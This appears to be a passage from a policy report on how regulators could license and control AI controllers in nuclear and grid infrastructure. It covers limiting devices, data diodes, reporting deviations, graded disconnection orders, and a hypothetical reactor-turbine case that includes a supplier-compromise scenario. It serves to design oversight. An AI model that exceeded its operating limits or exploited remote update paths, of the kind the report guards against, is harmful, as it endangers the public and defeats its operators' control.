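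Thapa and colleagues recommend bounded deployment, their term for tightly restricted use, as the default for high-risk, safety-critical or irreversible actions. The operator might at first let the model only read data, then let it propose actions, and finally let it carry out some of them, with a conventional system ready to take over. The researchers list engineering such systems as future work, so a regulator could adopt the principle now but would not yet have a proven design to recommend to operators.

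Network connections can cause trouble even without an attacker. In March 2008 an engineer updated software on one office computer at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. The update reset data on the control network, and the safety systems registered the missing readings as a drop in cooling water and shut the reactor down for about two days. Many nuclear plants now use data diodes, devices that let information flow out but not in. A supplier could monitor its AI model through a diode, and plant staff would test updates and install them by hand.

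Strict limits make AI less useful, and Stix and colleagues expect growing commercial and strategic pressure to relax them. An operator may ask for many small extensions to what the AI may do, each of which looks harmless. If each extension makes a particular type of accident 10% more frequent, ten extensions make it about 2.6 times as frequent (1.1¹⁰). The regulator should therefore compare each proposed system with the one it first approved, rather than with the most recently extended version.

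### Reporting incidents

Operators should report near misses as well as damage, as Ortega proposes for AI developers, because a controller that repeatedly reaches its limits may be about to cause an accident. But too many reports can overwhelm a regulator. If the limiting device intervened once a day at each of the 94 US reactors and operators reported each intervention separately, they would file more than 34,000 reports a year. A monthly count would show the same trend. Operators could file urgent reports only for a failed limiting device, an unexplained change in the model or signs of tampering.

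The Hawley–Blumenthal bill counts an AI system as out of control if it "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". This definition is so broad that, read literally, it includes a turbine controller that exceeds its limit by one megawatt for one second. Stix and colleagues would call that a "deviation", which causes little harm and is easy to stop. They use "loss of control" only for events severe enough to count as national emergencies or worse. A regime could collect reports of deviations as early warnings but reserve emergency powers for much more serious events.

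Duplicate reports would waste time during a crisis. A power company might have to report the same attack to its safety regulator, CISA and a new AI office, each with its own form and deadline. One office could receive the report and pass it to the others. Staff also need a reason to admit mistakes. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system can usually avoid a penalty, and a similar rule could encourage control room staff to report overriding the AI.

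### Orders to disconnect

A House bill of July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considered capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The government could instead restrict a risky model, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Capability for harm is a poor basis for such orders in infrastructure, because an AI that balances a grid could cause a catastrophe even while working perfectly. Switching it off suddenly could also cause one, much as the precautionary shutdown of the Colonial pipeline in 2021 caused fuel shortages.

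The law could give officials a series of steps and require them to use the mildest one that removes the danger:

1. Stop all updates to the model.
2. Narrow the range within which it can act.
3. Return the equipment to conventional or manual control.
4. Shut the equipment down.

The third step works only if the backup works. Operators could practise using it every three months, for example, with the AI off for a whole day, including peak demand. If a plant could not run without its AI, the regulator should refuse the licence. When an order affects many power stations, grid operators should decide the sequence so that ten stations do not change over in the same minute.

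A switch that let officials turn off AI remotely could help an attacker, because it would create a path from one government office into every plant. It is safer for officials to send an order that plant staff carry out by hand. Staff would need a quick way to confirm that the order was genuine, because a forged one could cause the outage the attacker wanted.

### Appeals, reviews and expiry dates

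Reuters reported that the senators who discussed giving the government power to block unsafe models considered letting companies challenge the decision in federal court. Although a company can tolerate some delay in releasing a model, an operator cannot keep using a compromised controller while judges deliberate. In urgent cases, the operator could obey the order first and receive a hearing within, for example, 14 days. If the order proved unjustified, the government could compensate the operator for its losses, which would also give officials a reason to be careful.

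Secret evidence makes a fair hearing harder. Britain uses "special advocates", security-cleared lawyers who see such evidence and argue for the person who cannot see it. After reading it, an advocate generally cannot discuss it with that person, so she may miss an innocent explanation that an engineer at the plant would recognise. An operator disputing a disconnection order would therefore need a cleared engineer as well as a lawyer. Applicants may also never learn why the security body refused them, so cleared inspectors from the safety regulator could audit past vetoes each year.

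Approvals should expire, since plants, models and attackers all change. Stix and colleagues recommend reviewing an AI system's limits at set intervals and whenever the risk changes. A licence might last three years, for example, with an earlier review after any retraining. If the regulator doesn't finish the review in time, the plant should return to conventional control instead of shutting down. Renewal dates should differ between plants, or a backlog could make a whole fleet switch to conventional control at once. Emergency orders need much shorter time limits, and officials should have to produce new evidence for each renewal.

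### A turbine under the three designs

In a hypothetical example, the company running an existing 1,000 MW American pressurised water reactor wants AI to adjust the turbine as the temperature of the river that cools the plant changes. The model could raise or lower output by up to 10 MW from a level chosen by a licensed reactor operator, at no more than 1 MW a minute, and could never take the reactor above its licensed power. A separate conventional device would enforce these illustrative limits, and the model would have no connection outside the plant.

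Although the turbine is not part of the reactor, opening its valves draws more steam, which cools the water returning to the core and speeds up the chain reaction. NRC rules therefore allow staff to operate such equipment only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator. In this case, the operator might consent in advance to any change within 10 MW.

Under an emergency-only regime, the company itself would review the change under section 50.59. The safety report for a typical plant of this type already covers a sudden 10% increase in steam demand, so a slow change of 1% would probably pass, and the company could then install the AI without outside approval. Under joint licensing, the company would apply to the NRC, which would check the limiting device and the worst case. The security body would have little reason to object to a model with no outside connection. Under security licensing,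 the security body would need the same analysis of steam and reactor power, and would probably borrow NRC engineers to understand it. The company might still need to complete its section 50.59 review, which would duplicate much of the work.

A year later the company asks to widen the range to 100 MW either way. It also asks to connect the model to its supplier, so the supplier can monitor and update it remotely, as it already does for 19 other reactors. A regulator should treat these as separate requests, because the wider range mainly raises a safety question and the connection mainly raises a security question. The safety report may cover one sudden increase in power but not hundreds of large swings a year, which put more strain on the fuel's metal casing.

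The two changes together are more dangerous than either alone. Someone who took over the supplier's computers could make 20 reactors move from 100 MW above their chosen levels to 100 MW below, a total change of 4,000 MW. Grid operators in continental Europe keep reserves for a sudden loss of only 3,000 MW. If the conventional devices still limited each turbine to 1 MW a minute, the change would take more than three hours, and other power stations could make up the difference. The limit on speed would protect the grid better than the limit on range, as long as the supplier could not change the speed limit.

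| | Who decides on the new requests | Main evidence | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security licensing** | The security body | Intelligence about the supplier, attack tests and borrowed engineering advice | It may refuse the connection, or demand clearances for the supplier's staff; the wider range waits until it has enough engineers |
| **Joint licensing** | The NRC, with a possible security veto | A year of operating records, new fuel analysis, attack tests and a secret report on the supplier | The range grows in stages, perhaps to 30 MW first; the supplier receives data through a diode and plant staff install updates |
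| **Emergency-only** | The company reviews the wider range first; the NRC decides if the change fails a test or weakens the plant's cybersecurity plan | The company's safety analysis and cybersecurity plan | Possibly the same limits and diode, but nobody has to check intelligence about the supplier |

Under all three designs, the ban on load following at existing US reactors would still stop the supplier from sending instructions to adjust their output to match grid demand.

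Now suppose an intelligence agency discovers foreign hackers in the supplier's network. Under security licensing, the security body could order all 20 reactors to disconnect within hours, but it might not know how this would affect the grid that evening. Under joint licensing, the security body would brief cleared NRC staff, who could issue an immediate order after agreeing on the sequence with grid operators. Under an emergency-only regime, the NRC could issue the same order if the intelligence agency thought to tell it. A gas-fired power station with the same supplier would be outside the NRC's authority, and the Energy Secretary might have to wait for the president to declare a grid security emergency before acting. If every plant had used a diode, the hackers could have read the plants' data but not sent them commands, and staff could keep the turbines running while they checked the last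 update.
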